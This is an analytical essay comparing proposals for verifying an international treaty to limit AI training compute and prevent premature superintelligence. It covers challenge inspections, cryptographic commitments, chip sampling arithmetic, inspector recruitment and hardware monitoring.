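*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a limit that 50 to 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025, and require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

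An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body would keep the chip registers, set procedures and test models, but the two governments would do much of the inspecting themselves. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before a run between the two limits could start. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take any data away. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on doing its own analysis.

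This design answers the objection about unequal burdens for the United States and China, since each inspects the other and has a veto, but it strengthens the objection for every other country. A French company training a medium-sized model would need written permission from an American and a Chinese official, while France might have no vote on the council. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar division between states.

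Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected party and the requesting party would both have to approve the inspectors, who would come from lists drawn up in advance. No party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

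Double approval lets a host exclude people it considers spies and gives the accuser a team it can trust. But a host could keep rejecting inspectors, as Iran has done with the IAEA, and the draft has no fallback if the two sides can't agree on a team. The consensus rule is a bigger weakness because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data center. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it.

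An earlier draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article X has the same 24-hour deadline and cap of 20 visits, but a majority of the council could order an inspection, and officials of a new treaty body would carry it out. Under Article VII, the same body would monitor chip use continuously and rerun sample jobs at its own facility. Using the body's officials addresses the objection to being inspected by a rival's. Khrushchev's objection to submitting to a third party remains, because other states could outvote the host, unless the council had only two members and a majority therefore required both.

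Even 24 hours is a long wait for inspectors who want to know what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three hours, so a site of that size could finish eight forbidden runs before the inspectors entered.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims it as its territory, so inspecting Taiwan's factories would raise a different kind of sovereignty dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the Agency and the United States.

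The draft also lets members respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centers. Concentrating chips in a few declared facilities makes them easier to monitor and, as Scher and colleagues point out, easier to disable. A government could therefore see the register of its chips as a list of targets. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members may consider this unfair.

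### Checking code without showing it to a rival

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, deliberately assume that verification will be difficult. In their scenario, developers can split a training run among many small data centers, and armed forces use AI for secret work that a treaty still has to cover. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes has three steps:

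1. A narrow-purpose device on the data center's network produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each job. This is a short string computed from the code and data. It reveals neither, but it will not match if anyone later alters them.
2. When inspectors want to check a job, the operator sends the encrypted code and data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment, run the inspecting side's tests and release only the results.

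Some AI chips already have security features that could replace the network device in producing the commitments. Harack and colleagues would use both methods if possible, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

This design answers the espionage and trade secret objections better than any rule about an inspector's nationality, because no person on the inspecting side sees the code. It is an attempt at what Daley calls filterability. It doesn't resolve the objection about control of standards. The inspecting side would want to keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them, while the inspected side would want to read every test in case one could leak its secrets. The neutral data center also has to be in some country, which could seize it if the agreement collapsed.

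Inspectors from both sides would still have to enter the ordinary data centers to examine the hardware and check that no unrecorded cable bypassed the device. AI chips fail often, and an inspector might have to watch each time a technician replaced one.

For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest a way for inspectors to monitor a data center without knowing where it is. Both sides would examine a small data center built into a shipping container and seal it. The host would then move it to a secret location, and sensors inside would keep reporting over the host's network that nobody had opened it. If the container lost contact for too long, the host would have to bring it back for another inspection. This would reduce the fear that a register of chips could be used as a list of targets. But a rival could set off small earthquakes or electromagnetic pulses in several places and work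 out the container's position from when the sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors might prevent this. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. The proposal draws on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller projects would escape scrutiny.

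| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Record traces of each job for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Show whether the declared jobs add up to all the computing that took place | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
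| Whistleblower programs | Encourage employees to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Find inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather information through agents, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong system. If a violation had a 50 percent chance of escaping each of three layers, and the layers failed independently, it would have a 12.5 percent chance of escaping all three. But the layers may not fail independently. A government that staffed a secret project with loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews. A flaw in the trusted computers could ruin the analysis of both the network taps and the power meters.

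The layers would help with the espionage objection because a government that won't let foreigners question its engineers might accept sealed devices, and one that rejects the devices might allow the questioning. They can't remove the objection, since one of the six layers is spying. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

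### Triggers, audited regulators and public records

Leklem and Maheshwari propose a hybrid in which continuous monitoring comes before visits. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and other sites when the data looked suspicious or a member asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Leklem and Maheshwari want this because states hesitate to accuse a country that a great power protects.

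An automatic trigger makes it harder for a host to blame an inspection on a rival's malice, since the same rule applies to every site. The dispute would then be over who writes the rule. A sensitive trigger would also cause many false alarms. If the network checked 1,000 data centers every week and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would face about 520 false alarms a year, more than twice the number of visits the OPCW made to industry in 2025. A less sensitive trigger would let an operator who knew the rule stay just below the threshold.

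In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave each government to inspect its own companies. The organization would audit each country's regulator, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

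Under this plan no foreign official would have to search a private building, which largely answers the objection about domestic law. It might also suit a government that rejects a global regulator but already has a domestic one. The burden would still be unequal, because the countries with the largest markets and the best chips would have the most power to punish the rest. The plan also depends on each regulator wanting to find violations. An auditor can check whether a regulator has good laws, enough staff and complete files, but a government that had approved a secret training run could keep all of these in order. The plan covers only civilian AI, where this danger is smaller.

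In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, then discusses three in detail. Krawec avoids the question of whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and software ranks them by relevance. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build an AI version without any government's permission, and no country would have to admit inspectors. It would burden countries unequally, however, because those with a free press and listed companies publish much more about themselves than those that censor.

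Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating because it needs the companies' cooperation. A compulsory inventory of a data center's hardware, modeled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA, gets a low rating because no international body can demand it. Krawec would keep these inventories confidential to protect trade secrets. The low rating reflects present conditions and doesn't count against including the inventory in a treaty, which would create the missing authority. Both the MIRI draft and the sampling method described below need such an inventory.

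The table compares the four designs that assign work to particular institutions.

| Design | Treaty staff | Governments | Private bodies | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council led by the United States and China | Keep registers, set procedures and test models | American and Chinese officials approve medium-sized training runs | No inspecting role | Cameras and meters, later devices in chips |
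| The book's draft treaty | Monitor chips and make challenge inspections | Supply intelligence and approve inspectors | No inspecting role | Much the same |
| Hybrid with automatic triggers | Run the network and visit sites | Supply data and request visits | Companies may volunteer data | Flag anomalies and trigger visits |
| Certified jurisdictions | Audit national regulators | Inspect their own companies | Could work for a regulator | Each regulator decides |

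Certified private monitors have almost no role in these plans, partly because the draft treaties are designed for cases where the violator may be a government, and a private firm has little protection against one. Private monitors fit most easily under certified jurisdictions, where they would answer to a national regulator whose work the treaty body would check.

### Checking 100,000 chips with a sample

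Both draft treaties require inspectors to confirm that declared chips are where the operator says they are. If an operator declares 100,000 chips and lists the serial number and position of each, inspectors choose positions at random and check that the listed chip is there and genuine.

If a share *f* of the chips is missing or swapped for something else, a single check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one problem must reduce that figure to 5 percent:

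(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

If 1 percent of the chips are missing or swapped, the right side is 298.1, so the inspectors need 299 checks. If 5 percent are missing or swapped, the right side is 58.4, so 59 checks are enough. The formula treats the checks as independent, but inspectors would not check the same chip twice, so their real chance of finding a missing or swapped chip is very slightly higher.

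The last column in the table shows roughly how long the missing chips would need to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. The estimates assume H100s running at half their maximum speed.

| Chips missing or swapped | Checks needed | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 59 | 2 days |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 12 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | 4 months |

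Sampling limits intrusion because inspectors checking whether 1 percent of 100,000 chips are missing need to look at only 299 of them, or 0.3 percent. The host can cover the rest, and nobody needs to see any software. The host still has to keep all the chips in place because it can't predict which ones the inspectors will choose. The number of checks depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 299 would also be enough for a million chips. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, so inspectors at a very large site should look for a smaller missing share.

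How inspectors choose the sample matters as much as its size. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips each, so inspectors could easily exceed 299 checks by opening five racks and checking all 360 chips inside. But if the operator had emptied 14 of about 1,400 racks, five racks chosen at random would have only a 5 percent chance of including an empty one. Inspectors therefore have to spread their checks across the building, which means walking through much more of it.

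Each check must also be reliable. If a good counterfeit fools the inspector one time in five, the number of checks needed for the 1 percent case rises from 299 to 373. Inspectors would also need seals or cameras for a few hours so that the host cannot move chips from checked racks to unchecked ones during the visit.

Sampling can't detect an undeclared site, because inspectors pick chips only from the operator's list. It also doesn't show what the chips have computed, so all 100,000 could be in place and undamaged while being used for a forbidden training run.

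### Hiring people whom AI companies want

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Leklem and Maheshwari, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector would earn about a quarter of what the lowest-paid of these engineers does. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

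Matching industry pay would be expensive for a treaty body but not for the governments that most want the inspections. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is more than the OPCW's whole verification budget but far less than the price of one large data center. Getting the salaries approved may be harder than funding them, since member states would have to agree to pay inspectors many times what they pay their own officials.

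Most of the work doesn't require expensive specialists. A technician with a few weeks' training can find a rack, read a serial number and inspect a seal. The treaty body would need specialists to decide whether training code contains a forbidden technique, or whether a test has measured a model's abilities properly. If specialists made up 50 of its 500 staff, the pay gap would affect a tenth of the inspectorate.

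Continuous monitoring would create a different shortage, because keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees. If the treaty kept one American and one Chinese inspector in each of 100 data centers at all times, it would need about 1,000 people, at least five times as many inspectors as the OPCW has. Scher and colleagues also want people at every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day their agreement takes effect. The parties would have to recruit and train them months before they knew whether the agreement would enter into force.

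Leklem and Maheshwari blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of expertise. The case for a limit is stronger in AI, where they estimate that the technology changes every 6 to 24 months, so an engineer hired seven years ago could be several generations out of date. But inspection skills, such as questioning a nervous manager or noticing that a seal looks wrong, improve with experience. An AI inspectorate could offer permanent careers to its inspectors and shorter terms to its engineers.

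Secondment would let the inspectorate borrow specialists from a government or company that kept paying them. UNSCOM did this, which was quick and cheap, but a host country may suspect, as Iraq did with some reason, that the inspectors still work for whoever lent them. The trade secret objection would be strongest against an engineer on loan from a company, who would inspect its competitors and then return to their job there.

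Contractors paid by the treaty body have clearer loyalties while the job lasts. Hiring twenty engineers for three months, at an annual rate of $1 million each, would cost $5 million. However, their next client might be the company they have just inspected, so the contract would need a waiting period before they could work there, and engineers would charge more to accept one. Short contracts could also be a problem for designation, the process by which states accept individual inspectors. A state that has adopted the Additional Protocol has three months to object to a new IAEA inspector. Under a similar rule, a three-month contract could end before the engineer was allowed to enter, so the treaty body would have to get a large pool of engineers approved in advance.

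A strict treaty would make it easier for an AI inspectorate to recruit staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and their proposed agreement would ban many of these researchers' current jobs. They cite a center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge elsewhere. An AI inspectorate could hire some of the displaced researchers for the same reason. Under a looser treaty that let companies keep developing models, the companies could outbid the inspectorate for researchers.

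### How far machines could replace visits

The IAEA already relies heavily on equipment. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. This equipment lets inspectors visit less often, but people still install, service and check it.

Some remote monitoring of AI is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, for billing. Software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, but in cooperative conditions. Researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, and enforcing a treaty would require detecting them.

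The mechanisms that would help a treaty most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip, for example, could record how many operations the chip had performed. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to get into enough chips, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and software can access them too easily for a rival state to trust them. Ansari warns that the delay could weaken the plan, which works best while only a few companies can make advanced chips.

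Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some of them after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a secure processor that monitors an existing chip could be ready to install in less than two years. Persuading rival governments to accept the equipment could take longer than building it.

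Until the technology matures, Scher and colleagues would either keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off. Their draft focuses on training and assumes that finished models could not contribute much to AI research as of August 2025. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading developers' research, so inspectors would also have to find out what finished models were working on. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than detecting a training run.

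Replacing an inspector with a machine also changes whom a state has to trust. If the counter is inside the chip, China would have to trust readings from a device designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust readings from one designed by Huawei. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Either government could suspect that the counter was also being used to spy on its owner, or that a secret signal could make it stop counting.

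Equipment outside the chip is easier to trust because it can be simple. The two sides could design it together and make it in an older factory that both could watch. They could also produce more devices than they need, take apart a random sample, using the same arithmetic as for the chips, and install the rest. These steps would make it much harder to hide a listening device in the equipment, as American technicians reportedly did in Iraq.

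Some proposed devices could also switch chips off. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. This could threaten a government whose hospitals or banks used those chips more than a visiting inspector, who can only write a report. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action. If the council consisted only of the United States and China, that would protect those two countries but none of the agreement's other members.

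Ansari argues that treaty equipment has to reveal tampering reliably, but doesn't have to withstand every attack by a government. This is a realistic standard, and the IAEA's seals work on the same principle. But it means that someone has to inspect any device that reports a problem. If a network of 10,000 devices averaged one fault per device every ten years, about 1,000 would need a visit each year. A state could hide its tampering among the ordinary breakdowns, especially if it could also delay the inspector's visa.
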